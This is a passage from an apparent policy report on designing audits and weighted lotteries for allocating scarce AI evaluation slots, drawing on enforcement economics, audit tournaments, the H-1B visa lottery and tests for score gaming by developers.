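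Winston Harrington's 1988 explanation, as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe it, is that a regulator can raise the long-run penalty for violations by dividing firms into a cooperative class and a non-cooperative one. A firm caught violating moves to the non-cooperative class, where it faces tougher treatment. It can return to the cooperative class by behaving well.

Suppose each developer gains $6 million a round by violating, and the law caps the penalty at $5 million, so even a guaranteed audit would not deter anyone. The allocator creates a strict group with a 75% chance of an audit and an ordinary group with an 18.75% chance. A developer leaves the strict group when an audit finds it compliant. On average, two developers are in the strict group and eight are in the ordinary one, and together the groups use three audits a round.

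A developer that violates in the strict group expects to pay $3.75 million in penalties. It also gives up a 75% chance of returning to the ordinary group, where violating is much less risky. If developers value the next round at 90% of the current one, that lost chance is worth about $3.6 million. Violating therefore costs about $7.4 million and complying costs $6 million, so the developer complies.

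However, the eight developers in the ordinary group still violate the rules. Two compliant developers are better than none, and regulators might accept this result for minor pollution, but it would be a poor one for serious AI risks.

History is more useful when the ordinary penalty is already close to sufficient. Suppose all ten developers face a 30% chance of an audit, the penalty is $5 million, and hosting an audit costs $1 million. The draw alone deters violations worth up to $1.5 million. If the allocator also promises to audit any violator it catches in each of the next five rounds, that developer can expect 3.5 more audits than usual. These raise the total loss from being caught to $8.5 million, which deters violations worth up to $2.55 million.

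While everyone complies, this promise uses no audits. But the allocator has only three audits a round, so it could not keep the promise if four developers violated at once.

Shimshack and Ward (2018) found a similar advantage in enforcement of the US Clean Water Act. An additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators instead of frequent ones. Threatening infrequent violators took fewer resources because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat. Those violators were not more responsive to it. An allocator that spends all its extra audits on repeat offenders may therefore neglect the developers it could deter with the fewest resources.

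Other evidence for history-based audits is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory and found that compliance did not change as sharply as the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the original puzzle, that an agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. High compliance by itself therefore doesn't show that firms fear being moved to a stricter group.

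Changing the audit rule may do nothing if violations have no consequences. *Audit Rates and Compliance* (Lindeboom, van der Klaauw and Vriend) reports a large field experiment on applications for long-term care. Neither changing the rate of random audits nor switching to conditional audits had a significant effect on the number or quality of applications. The paper's preferred explanation is that the audits carried no direct sanctions. On that explanation, *F* in the deterrence condition was close to zero, so a higher *q* made little difference.

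### Audit tournaments

History-based audits take several rounds to work. In an audit tournament, the regulator instead compares firms within a single round, and the firms compete to avoid being picked. *Environmental compliance through endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, McKee and Vossler, 2009) describes a regulator that can audit only some of the firms in an industry. The regulator ranks them by their reported emissions, adjusted for an imperfect estimate of each firm's output, and audits those that appear to have disclosed the least. In a "yardstick" version, a firm's chance of an audit depends on how its report compares with the average of the others.

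The allocator could roughly estimate each AI developer's risk itself and audit the three developers whose reported risk falls furthest below its estimate. A developer that understates its risk by slightly less then risks a smaller penalty and is less likely to be audited.

*Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) shows that firms disclose more under either version than under random audits. Compliance can be high even when audits are so rare that no firm would comply if they were random, because a firm that hides a lot stands out from the rest. The laboratory experiments varied the chance of an audit, the cost of disclosing emissions, and the cost of having hidden emissions revealed. They also compared fully accurate audits with audits with random errors and with biased audits.

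In *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) note that this earlier experiment found more honest reporting under the competitive audits. They then ran their own experiment with 120 undergraduates at Purdue University, who stayed in fixed groups of five for 25 periods. In each period, a student chose an output from 0 to 40 units and reported an amount to a computer acting as the regulator. More output earned the student more money but imposed a cost on the whole group.

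Each reported unit cost the student 0.70 experimental dollars, so underreporting saved money. The computer inspected two of the five students in every period. In half the groups, it chose them at random. In the others, it estimated each student's output, with a random error of up to 17 units either way, and inspected the two with the largest gaps between estimate and report.

A student caught hiding *u* units paid a fine of

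*F*(*u*) = *u*²/40 + 0.7*u*.

Under random inspection, the chance of paying was always 40%. A student who wanted to maximise average earnings would keep hiding units until one more added as much to the expected fine as it saved:

0.4 × *F*′(*u*) = 0.7,

where *F*′(*u*) is the increase in the fine per extra unit. The solution is 21 units. In the tournament, another hidden unit also raised the chance of an inspection by 1/34, because the error in the estimate covered a range of 34 units. The condition became

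0.4 × *F*′(*u*) + *F*(*u*)/34 = 0.7,

and its solution is 8.9 units. The students hid less than this in both versions:

| Result | Random audits | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Units hidden, predicted | 21 | 8.9 |
| Units hidden, average of all periods | About 15 | About 4 |
| Units hidden, average of last five periods | About 19 | About 4 |
| Share of students underreporting | About 80% | About 74% |
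| Efficiency | 61% | 77% |

Efficiency is the group's total benefit, minus the costs of output, as a share of the highest it could have achieved. It was higher in the tournament because students also produced less, which the theory had not predicted. Unlike the tournament groups, the random groups learned to hide more over time.

The tournament reduced how much students hid, but the difference in the share who hid something was not statistically significant. Across both versions, 58% of the students reported honestly in three periods or fewer. A tournament therefore works better for quantities, such as how often a safeguard fails, than for duties that a developer either meets or breaks, such as reporting a serious incident.

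Inspectors also found less in the tournament. The students they inspected had hidden an average of 5.7 units, compared with 15.0 under random inspection. An allocator that judged its audits by how much wrongdoing they uncovered would have chosen random inspection, even though it prevented less wrongdoing.

The students earned about $20 each and all faced the same costs and rules, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size among AI companies. An honest developer with an unusual model might have a large gap only because the allocator's estimate was wrong. Cason and colleagues suggest running separate tournaments for groups of similar firms, but there are few frontier developers to divide. They also cite a model by Oestreich in which moderate competition to avoid audits produces lower emissions than random audits, but intense competition produces higher emissions.

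*Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) combines tournaments with history by having firms compete to avoid being targeted for future audits. This could help an allocator whose audits take months, because the comparison in one round would determine which developers face more scrutiny in the next.

### How many audits it takes to find a failure

An allocator may also want to know how likely its audits are to find a problem that already exists. If a share *f* of items would fail, and the auditor picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

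1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this formula to plan audits inside AI companies. They propose that auditors question employees about research carried out largely by AI, to check that someone at the company understands it. If a quarter of the research projects would fail, 17 random audits would find at least one failure with about 99% probability. Rarer failures require many more:

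| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that an audit always recognises a failure. If 25% of projects would fail and an audit recognises a failure only 80% of the time, a 99% chance of finding at least one takes 21 audits instead of 17. Smaller pools need fewer audits. If audits catch every failure, 13 are enough for a pool of 40 projects, ten of which would fail. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they are concentrated in one team, a sample that leaves out that team will miss them all, so the auditor should sample from every team.

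By the same arithmetic, three audits among ten developers may reveal an industry-wide problem but miss a single offender. A uniform draw will include at least one violator 92% of the time if five of the ten are violating, but only 30% of the time if one is.

Bodkin and colleagues recommend using warning signs to choose audits when failures are rare, but choosing some at random so that the company can track trends. Auditors would have to carry out the randomly chosen audits, but could drop others after an initial review. If they could drop the random ones too, they might drop those that looked difficult, and the results would no longer represent the company's work as a whole.

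In their proposal, a company that fails an audit must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until it fixes the problem. If the audit meeting does not happen in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. An allocator that audits whole developers needs a similar rule, because a developer with something to hide would otherwise prefer to delay the audit.

### When an examination is both wanted and feared

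Some examinations offer a reward for passing and a penalty for failing. Suppose a certificate is worth $10 million to a developer, and an examination that uncovers a violation costs it $20 million. If the developer thinks it has a chance *x* of failing, its average gain from being examined is

10 × (1 − *x*) − 20 × *x* = 10 − 30*x*,

in millions of dollars. A developer wants the slot if it thinks its chance of failing is less than one in three. Confident developers will compete for slots, and those with more to hide will stay away.

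A larger penalty can make this worse. If failure cost $40 million, only developers with less than a one-in-five chance of failing would apply. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) studies a related problem, in which firms can comply with the rules, violate them, or stay out of the regulated activity. When regulators also reward firms with good records, the largest possible penalty may not be the best one.

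The allocator can split the slots into a certification pool and an enforcement pool. Developers would apply to the certification pool, and the allocator would choose among them with a capped lottery that favours high scores. The enforcement pool would include every developer, whether or not it had applied, and the allocator would select from it based on risk, giving every developer at least a minimum chance of selection. The allocator needs a legal power or a prior agreement to examine developers in the enforcement pool, because those it most needs to examine would otherwise refuse.

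Splitting the slots makes sense when some developers want the examination, others want to avoid it, and the allocator can compel the reluctant ones. If nearly every developer wants a slot, a single pool with penalties for false claims is simpler. The allocator should put all its slots into enforcement if almost none do. With only three slots, a split means that penalties must be much larger. Reserving one slot for a uniform enforcement draw gives each of the ten developers a 10% chance of being audited, so the penalty has to be ten times the gain from violating, compared with 3.3 times if all three slots were for enforcement.

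A place in the certification pool should not exempt a developer from enforcement. If a violator faces a 10% chance of an audit that would cost it $20 million, an exemption is worth $2 million. Adding this to the value of a certification slot raises it from $10 million to $12 million and lowers the safe slope for the lottery from 2 percentage points per point of score to about 1.7.

The allocator also has to decide what certification evaluators may pass on to enforcement. Developers who doubt their own compliance won't apply if evaluators report every violation, but an evaluator that can't report anything could discover a serious danger and be unable to warn anyone. A reasonable compromise is to publish a short list of dangers that evaluators must report, and to let developers fix lesser problems before reapplying for a certificate.

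## Running the draw and blocking duplicate entries

A lottery deters gaming only if developers believe the stated chances and can't multiply their entries. The allocator therefore needs a draw that anyone can check and a definition of an entrant that developers can't easily get around.

### The order of events

The allocator should run each round in this order:

1. Publish the rule, including the slope, the definition of an entrant and the exact source of the random number.
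2. Close entries at a fixed time.
3. Freeze the scores and the order of the list.
4. Publish each developer's chance, and allow a few days for developers to report errors.
5. Take the random number from the source named in the rule.
6. Publish the number, the calculation and the winners.
7. Hear appeals about whether the allocator followed the rule.

The random number should come from a public source that neither the allocator nor any developer controls, such as a national lottery or a randomness beacon (a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times). The allocator should name the exact draw in advance and say what it will use if that draw doesn't take place. Otherwise the allocator could look at several draws and use the one it liked best.

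Under the clipped linear lottery, publishing a developer's chance of selection usually reveals its score too, because anyone who knows the slope can calculate the score from it. Applicants should know this before they enter.

Enforcement audits need a different arrangement because the selected developers must not find out early. Before the public draw, the allocator can choose a long secret number and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, which lets others confirm the number later without revealing it beforehand. The allocator then combines the secret number with the publicly drawn one to select developers, and reveals the secret number once the audits have begun.

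### Selecting exactly three developers

It takes some care to draw three developers with unequal chances. If the allocator put weighted tickets in a hat and removed each winner, A would have about a 60% chance of a slot instead of the 66.5% that the clipped linear lottery promises. Systematic sampling, a standard method in surveys, gives exactly the stated chances. The allocator lays the chances end to end on a line, which is three units long because the chances add up to three:

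| Developer | Chance | Segment of the line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66.5% | 0 to 0.665 |
| B | 54.5% | 0.665 to 1.210 |
| C | 46.5% | 1.210 to 1.675 |
| D | 38.5% | 1.675 to 2.060 |
| E | 34.5% | 2.060 to 2.405 |
| F | 30.5% | 2.405 to 2.710 |
| G | 22.5% | 2.710 to 2.935 |
| H | 6.5% | 2.935 to 3 |

It then draws one random number *u* between 0 and 1 and selects the developers whose segments contain *u*, *u* + 1 and *u* + 2. If *u* is 0.30, the points are 0.30, 1.30 and 2.30, so A, C and E win. No segment is longer than 1, so nobody can win twice, and each developer's chance of winning equals the length of its segment.

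The allocator has to freeze the scores before drawing the random number *u*, because a small change in a score can alter the result. If *u* is 0.67, A narrowly misses a slot that one extra point would have won. Anyone who knew *u* before the scores were frozen could work out which extra point would win a slot.

With the list in score order, only eight combinations of winners are possible, and D and E can never win together. The allocator can avoid fixed patterns like this by shuffling the list with the same public source before the draw. Shuffling doesn't change any developer's individual chance of winning.

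Developers should challenge their scores before the draw, when nobody knows who will benefit. Afterwards, only losers have a reason to complain, and if a successful appeal led to a new draw, every loser would appeal. The allocator can instead correct the chance of the developer that appealed. If H lost with a 6.5% chance but should have had 20%, the allocator could give it a separate draw for an additional slot, with a chance of

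(0.20 − 0.065) / (1 − 0.065) ≈ 14%.

This brings H's overall chance to 20% and takes nothing from the winners.

### The temptation to pick the top scores

Once a lottery has removed developers' reason to game their scores, the allocator could use the ungamed scores to pick A, B and C instead. That would raise the average true score of those chosen from 79.6 to 84.7. But developers who expected the allocator to do this would start gaming again.

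*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example of this commitment problem. Half of the applicants are qualified and half are not. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted, and an unqualified applicant loses 0.5 by making themselves look qualified. If the institution accepts only those who look qualified, all the unqualified applicants do this, so its decisions are right only half the time, and no other deterministic rule does better.

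Suppose the institution instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of everyone else. An applicant who fakes now gains 0.5 and loses 0.5, so nobody bothers, and the institution is right 75% of the time. But because nobody fakes, the institution can see exactly who is qualified. It could be right every time by rejecting the rest, and applicants who expected this would fake.

They prove that this happens whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Once applicants have responded to the rule, the institution always has a more accurate option than keeping its promise. It will choose at random among applicants with the same score only if they are as likely to be qualified as not, and then choosing at random adds no accuracy. The proof covers applicants ranked on a single score and an institution that cares only about accuracy.

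Concern for its reputation may not keep the allocator honest either. If it broke its promise in the running example, it would get an average of 84.7 once. In the spending race that might follow, developers would waste $19.2 million a round, but the allocator's average would be 80.8, still higher than the lottery's 79.6. An allocator that cares only about whom it selects would therefore have no reason to keep its word.

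Commitment is harder with several evaluators. Braverman and Garg point out that each institution has little reason to use a lottery for the good of the whole market, and that the right odds depend on how many institutions there are. Suppose three evaluators each ran a lottery on the same score with a slope of 0.02, and each slot were worth $10 million. One extra point could raise a developer's chances in all three lotteries, so it would be worth up to $0.6 million but cost $0.2 million to gain. The evaluators would need to agree on slopes that add up to no more than 0.02.

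### Noisier scores and other safeguards

Their alternative is to make the scores noisier, so that the institution never has the information that would tempt it to break its promise. In the same example, suppose unqualified applicants look qualified half the time by chance, and the institution accepts everyone who looks qualified. It is again right 75% of the time, and faking still isn't worth it. But now the institution has no better option, because it can't tell which accepted applicants were lucky.

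Noise can also help when some applicants can game more easily than others. In one of their cases, two equally qualified groups of the same size have gaming costs that differ by a factor of ten. Honest scores would allow a certain improvement over guessing. By their formulas, a single cutoff on exact scores achieves 88% of that improvement, and a cutoff on noisy scores achieves 91%. They present these cases as simple examples and leave the general question open.

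In the running example with a fixed pass mark, random error would need a standard deviation of about 20 points to keep the value of an extra point below its cost. A test with only five questions has about that much error. A pass mark of 83 would then select three of the ten developers on average. Developers I and J, which have no chance in the clipped linear lottery, would pass about 5% and 2% of the time. The average true score of those chosen would be about 78.5, roughly a point lower than in that lottery. Developers might find such a short test harder to accept than an open lottery, and those allowed to retake it could submit their luckiest result.

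Most allocators would find it easier to hand the draw to a separate organisation, which could hold the scores, run the lottery and publish the calculation so that any departure from the rule would be obvious. Changes to the rule should apply only from the next round. The allocator should reserve any slot for urgent cases before it sees the scores. It should also check that a lottery is legal, since Braverman and Garg note that some laws may require identical applicants to receive identical outcomes.

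### How duplicate entries defeat a lottery

Even when extra points aren't worth buying, extra entries may be. In a uniform draw of three from ten, a developer with one entry has a 30% chance of a slot. If it files three entries and everyone else files one, there are twelve entries, and its chance of at least one slot is

1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10) ≈ 62%.

The increase is worth about $3.2 million and may require only some paperwork. Each other developer's chance falls to 25%. If all ten developers file three entries, each has a 28% chance of at least one slot, slightly less than at the start because some developers win more than once.

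Duplicates work even better in the clipped linear lottery. If D enters three copies of its model, each with a score of 76, each copy has a 31% chance. In score order, the copies sit next to each other on the line and together take up less than one unit, so the draw never selects two of them and their chances add up. D's chance of a slot rises from 38.5% to 92%. Shuffling the list would reduce the advantage but not remove it.

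Charging for each entry is a poor way to prevent duplicates when slots are so valuable. In the uniform draw, a second entry raises a developer's chance from 30% to 49%, an increase worth $1.9 million. A fee high enough to deter second entries would also exclude small developers with only one entry.

### The H-1B visa lottery

The US lottery for H-1B visas has had a large-scale problem with duplicate entries. These visas let employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Since 2020, employers have entered the lottery by filing a short online registration for each worker. Several employers could register the same person, and each registration counted as a separate entry.

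The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) received 780,884 H-1B visa registrations for fiscal year 2024, according to its *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024). It suspected that some employers were working together to enter the same people repeatedly. From the next draw, DHS gave each person one chance, however many employers registered them. If the person won, all of those employers could apply for the visa. Employers also had to give the person's passport or travel document details, and DHS could reject registrations that used different documents for the same person.

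Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, reported the number of eligible registrations before and after the change:

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For people with more than one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (before) | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 (after) | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 (after) | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

Weaker demand cannot easily explain the first year's drop. Registrations for people with only one registration rose by 21%, from about 350,000 to 423,000, while registrations for people with more than one fell by 88%. Some of the increase probably came from people who would previously have had several. The later decline is harder to interpret because the registration fee also rose from $10 to $215. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* credits both the fee and the one-chance rule with discouraging registrations.

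DHS had also proposed to stop related companies from registering the same person, but left this out of the 2024 rule. Extra registrations no longer improved anyone's chances, so DHS had less need to work out which companies were related.

DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) then changed the odds by giving each person between one and four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the job offer reaches for that occupation and area. A 2021 rule would have filled the places from the highest level down, much like a strict cutoff, but a court threw it out because DHS had issued it improperly. DHS later concluded that the 2021 rule would have left entry-level workers with little or no chance.

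Some commenters wanted DHS to select purely by salary. They cited research suggesting that this could raise the median H-1B salary by 52%, compared with 3% for the weighted lottery. DHS replied that selecting by salary would unfairly favour some professions and expensive cities.

In the weighted lottery, the chance of selection still jumps from one wage level to the next. Foster Global's *USCIS to Implement a Weighted Selection System for H-1B Cap Petitions* gives the predicted changes in a person's chance as −48%, +3%, +55% and +107%, from the lowest wage level to the highest. Each step up therefore adds about half the chance everyone had before the weighting, so an employer just below a wage level has a strong reason to reach it.

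Commenters warned that employers could do this on paper, by reclassifying a job or claiming the employee would work in a cheaper area. DHS requires the visa application to match the registration. It can also reject a later application that lowers the wage if it concludes the employer was trying to improve its odds unfairly.

If several employers register the same person at different wage levels, DHS uses the lowest level. This removes the benefit of adding an inflated offer, but a person with a genuine offer at the top level drops from four entries to one if another employer registers them at the bottom level. DHS expects employers and workers to discuss this beforehand.

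The government announced the end of the first weighted selection on 31 March 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* gives a preliminary official count of 211,600 registrations, down 38.5% from the year before. Only 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level. These figures don't show how many employers raised wages and how many reclassified jobs, and a new $100,000 fee on some visa applications may explain part of the fall in registrations.

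### What counts as one entrant

DHS could use passports to identify people in the H-1B lottery, but a company can create a new subsidiary whenever it wants another entry. Counting models instead of companies doesn't solve this, because a developer can turn one model into ten slightly different ones. The H-1B lottery has a similar gap, since it counts each worker once but an employer with one vacancy could register several candidates for it. DHS treats those registrations as invalid because they don't represent genuine job offers.

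An allocator could define an entrant as all the companies under common control, and allow each entrant to put forward one model. The main cases would then be:

| Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Parent company and subsidiaries | One entrant |
| Variants from the same main training run | One model |
| One company builds a model and another deploys it | One joint entry for that model |
| An investor has a minority stake and no say over releases | Separate entrants |
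| An independent company modifies an open-weight model | Separate entrant, with the evaluation focused on its changes |
| A company splits in two after the allocator publishes the rule | One entrant until the following year |

Control is the hardest term to define. Commenters complained that DHS's test for related companies relied on general factors such as family ties, proximity and leadership. A fixed threshold, such as owning half of the voting shares, is clearer, but a company could get around it by owning 49%. The allocator could combine the threshold with a test of who can decide when a model is released or who can change its weights. Applicants should have to disclose their owners and partners, and those who lie should lose their slot.

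If two entries turn out to belong to the same entrant, the allocator can follow DHS's approach and merge them at the lower score. This removes the benefit of entering several variants hoping one gets lucky. But every entry should require the developer's signature, because otherwise a rival could enter one of the developer's weaker models to drag down the developer's score.

### Withdrawals, resale and agreements

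Developers may enter before they know whether they will have a model ready. DHS saw employers using registrations as placeholders for workers they might want to hire, and it sometimes has to run further selection rounds when too few winners apply for visas. An allocator with three slots is less able to absorb dropouts. It could require developers to provide working access to the model before the draw, and bar those that withdraw without a good reason from the next round.

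If a winner withdraws, the allocator should run the lottery again among the remaining entrants. Giving the slot to the highest-scoring loser would create another strict cutoff. When each of the three winners has a 10% chance of withdrawing, there is a 27% chance that at least one slot opens up, so being first in line would be worth about $2.7 million. A second draw makes each point slightly more valuable, so the slope should be slightly lower from the start.

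Winners should not be able to sell their slots. If A would pay $20 million for one, a slot could be worth up to $20 million to every developer, and the safe slope would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Resale would also attract companies that don't want an evaluation. DHS lets only the employer whose registration won, or that employer's legal successor, apply for the visa. An allocator could similarly tie each slot to the model named in the entry, so the slot would stay with the model if another company bought the developer.

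Agreements between developers are less of a threat to the clipped linear lottery than they might seem. If *m* developers have chances between 0 and 1, and *g* of them form a group, a point bought by one member raises the group's combined chance by

*w* × (1 − *g*/*m*),

where *w* is the slope. Part of the buyer's gain comes from its partners. With two partners among eight developers, an extra point adds 1.5 percentage points to their combined chance. This is worth $0.15 million and costs $0.2 million. Lowering a member's score doesn't help the group either, because outsiders get the chances it gives up.

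Gaming is more dangerous when developers share its cost. If four of the eight developers train on the same set of test-like questions, and $0.2 million of work raises all four scores by a point, their combined chance of winning a slot rises by four percentage points. That increase is worth $0.4 million, so the group gains $0.2 million. The allocator should therefore prohibit applicants from sharing material designed to raise the score.

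A developer could also persuade a friendly company to enter with no intention of hosting an evaluator. If that company won, it could withdraw or share the results. H-1B employers must certify that they haven't worked with others to improve a worker's chances unfairly, and DHS looks for patterns of winners that never apply for the visa. An allocator could require the same promise and record which entrants withdraw and who benefits.

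## Testing the rule and watching for gaming

Every safe slope calculated so far depends on what a slot is worth and what gaming costs, and the allocator can only estimate both. It can find some mistakes before launch by trying to game its own rule, and others afterwards by comparing the scores developers submit with what evaluators find.

### Searching for profitable moves

Before launch, the allocator should calculate each developer's best response, the score that would benefit it most given what the others do. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, developed a method for auctions that also works here. They call a rule γ-incentive compatible if no participant can gain more than γ by misreporting. To estimate γ, they take a sample of participants, try many pairs of true and reported values on a grid, and record the largest average gain.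 An allocator would also subtract the gaming cost from the gain.

A coarse grid can miss the best move if the rule has jumps. Under the strict cutoff, a search that tried only multiples of ten would find that D gains $7.2 million by moving to 90, but would miss the move to 81, which gains $9 million. Balcan and colleagues prove that the error stays small if few jumps fall between neighbouring grid points. The clipped linear lottery has no jumps, so trying every whole point is enough.

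The search should also let developers respond to each other in turn until none wants to change its strategy. Otherwise it would miss defensive gaming, such as developer A's under a strict cutoff.

The allocator should then repeat the search with different slot values and gaming costs. The next table keeps the gaming cost at $0.2 million a point and shows the most any one developer could gain if the others stayed honest.

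| Value of a slot | Strict cutoff | Clipped linear, slope 0.02 | Clipped linear, slope 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $4.0 million (D) | None | None |
| $10 million | $9.0 million (D) | None | None |
| $20 million | $19.0 million (D) | $6.0 million (H) | None |
| $40 million | $39.0 million (D) | $20.6 million (I) | $9.6 million (J) |
| Average true score of those chosen, if all are honest | 84.7 | 79.6 | 76.6 |

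With these ten developers, a slope of 0.02 is safe until a slot is worth about $11.4 million. Above that, every extra point is worth buying, and developers with low scores gain the most because they have the most points left to buy. An allocator that watched only the developers near the top would miss them. Halving the slope keeps the rule safe up to about $22 million but lowers the average true score by three points.

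That loss depends on how far apart the scores are, so the allocator should compare rules on many plausible sets of scores. If the ten developers' scores were one point apart, from 70 to 79, a lottery with a slope of 0.02 would give an average selected score of 75.1, compared with 74.5 for a uniform draw and 78 for a strict cutoff with honest scores. The lottery would keep only 16% of the cutoff's advantage over the uniform draw, compared with two-thirds in the running example. But less would be at stake, because the cutoff's average would be only about three points higher than the lottery's.

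### Hiring people to break the rule

A grid search tests only moves that someone thought to include. Balcan and colleagues give the example of the auction that the US government used to buy back broadcasting licences. It was open to manipulation because many owners had several stations, although some people hailed it as obviously incentive compatible. Similarly, a search over scores would not reveal that D can raise its chance of a slot to 92% by entering three copies of its model.

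The allocator should give an outside team the full rules, including the definitions and deadlines, and pay it for each profitable move it finds. The payment could be a share of what a developer would have gained, so that the team looks for the most damaging moves. The team should include someone who has worked at an AI developer and someone who knows company law, since the best move may be to set up a new subsidiary or withdraw at the right time. The allocator should fix what the team finds and then hire a different team, because the first may keep returning to the same ideas.

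### A simulation of the evaluation market

These tests cover developers competing for slots, but customers, investors and regulators also react to scores. Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated some of these reactions in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Their simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models decide for the developers, funders and regulator, while fixed rules govern the customers and the media outlet. In a second version, fixed rules govern everyone.

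Each simulated developer divides its budget between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds. Its models have six skills, such as reasoning and coding, and each of 13 benchmarks weights those skills differently. The developers can't see the exact weights but learn about them from their scores. The main result is the gap between a published benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark measures.

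Replacing public benchmarks with withheld ones narrowed this gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. On those three, the gap widened in all ten runs with language models. The withheld tests weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. For example, the public clinical benchmark mostly measured knowledge, while the withheld version gave more weight to general reasoning, in which the developers had invested heavily. Their scores rose, but customers were no better served. When the withheld tests used the same weights as the public ones, the gap did not widen consistently on any benchmark.

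An allocator that plans to use unpublished questions should therefore check that they measure the same skills as the published ones. The simulation is weaker evidence about how much secrecy reduces gaming. It uses a single change in weights to represent memorised questions, training on similar tasks and deliberately different questions, so it can't separate their effects. In the version with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from rescoring the same skills, and very little came from developers changing their behaviour.

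Dave and colleagues also tried letting the evaluator earn money from developers. Paying developers could submit several versions of a model each round and publish the best score, and they got advance information about how they would score on new benchmarks. In two runs with language models, the average gap widened by 0.011 and 0.008, compared with typical scores of around 0.7. Market concentration fell in those two runs but rose in 30 runs with fixed rules, and neither result was statistically firm. Because the fees came with retries and advance information, the comparison can't show whether payment alone would corrupt an evaluator.

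The paper presents the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a prediction of any real market. Nobody can observe developers' true skills or customers' true satisfaction, so there is little to check the simulation against. The results also depend on whose satisfaction counts. When the gap was measured using only the customers who care most about safety, the direction changed on four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation also has no scarce evaluation slots, so an allocator can use it to find things to check but not to decide which lottery to use.

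### Scores that bunch above a threshold

Once the rule is running, one sign of gaming is unusually many scores just above a threshold. If developers can't control their scores exactly, about as many should land just below the threshold as just above it. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes a simple density test that counts the scores within a narrow band on each side and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. A split of 53 to 47 is unremarkable, because chance would produce one at least that uneven about 62% of the time.

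*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) presents a more formal test. It estimates the distribution of scores separately on each side of the threshold and checks whether the two curves meet there. The result depends on how wide a band of scores around the threshold the researcher uses.

With few developers, the test can detect only extreme cases. If there are five developers within the band, chance alone would put them all on the same side of the threshold 6% of the time, so it takes six out of six to get below the usual 5% standard. Even then, bunching above the threshold doesn't prove gaming, since developers might have repaired real faults until they passed.

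The test also works only if the allocator announces the threshold in advance. In a ranking, the last winner's score sets the cutoff, so someone is always exactly on it. The clipped linear lottery has no large threshold to test, but the scheme around it may have one, such as a minimum score to enter or a pass mark for a certificate.

### Jumps before a deadline

Banks provide the best evidence of this kind of gaming. International regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, based mainly on their year-end balance sheets. A higher score can mean that a bank has to hold more capital. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a working paper from the Basel Committee, which sets these standards, finds causal evidence that banks respond by temporarily shrinking the activities that count towards the score. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias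 and Welz, 2024) attributes about half of the year-end drop in one large class of derivatives to the scoring system. That amounts to 3% to 5% of global activity.

*GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, published by the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes how widespread this is. It examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case for systematic manipulation, noting that other economic forces could affect banks at the same time. The objection matters for AI too, because a developer might release a better model just before a deadline for ordinary commercial reasons.

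An allocator can partly separate the two by comparing the ranked test with a similar test that doesn't count toward the ranking. If a developer's ranked score rises by eight points in the last month and its unranked score rises by three, the other five points need an explanation.

The Basel Committee responded by consulting on using averages instead of year-end figures. The Committee preferred daily averages, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. Averaging works well against temporary inflation of the figures. If the allocator averaged a developer's user count over 12 months, a burst of free trials in the final month would have only a twelfth of its former effect. Averaging does less against a model trained on the test questions, because that model will keep scoring well until the questions change.

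### Claims that exceed the evaluated score

The most direct sign of gaming is a submitted score that falls when an evaluator repeats the test. Most developers' published claims can't be checked this way. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of the 40, at least some scores for competing models came from other reports, which may have used different test conditions.

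An allocator can compare its winners' scores, but the winners are not typical developers. Under a strict cutoff, some developers win partly because their tests happened to go well, so winners' scores will tend to fall on a repeat test even if nobody gamed the ranking. The losers' scores may be inflated more or less than the winners', and the allocator won't know which.

### How a lottery helps measure gaming

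A lottery solves much of this problem because the allocator knows each developer's chance of being selected. A winner that had a one-in-four chance can stand in for four developers like itself. If *g*ᵢ is the inflation that an evaluator finds in winner *i*'s score, and *p*ᵢ was its chance of a slot, then the average inflation among all *N* developers is estimated by

(1/*N*) × Σ *g*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ,

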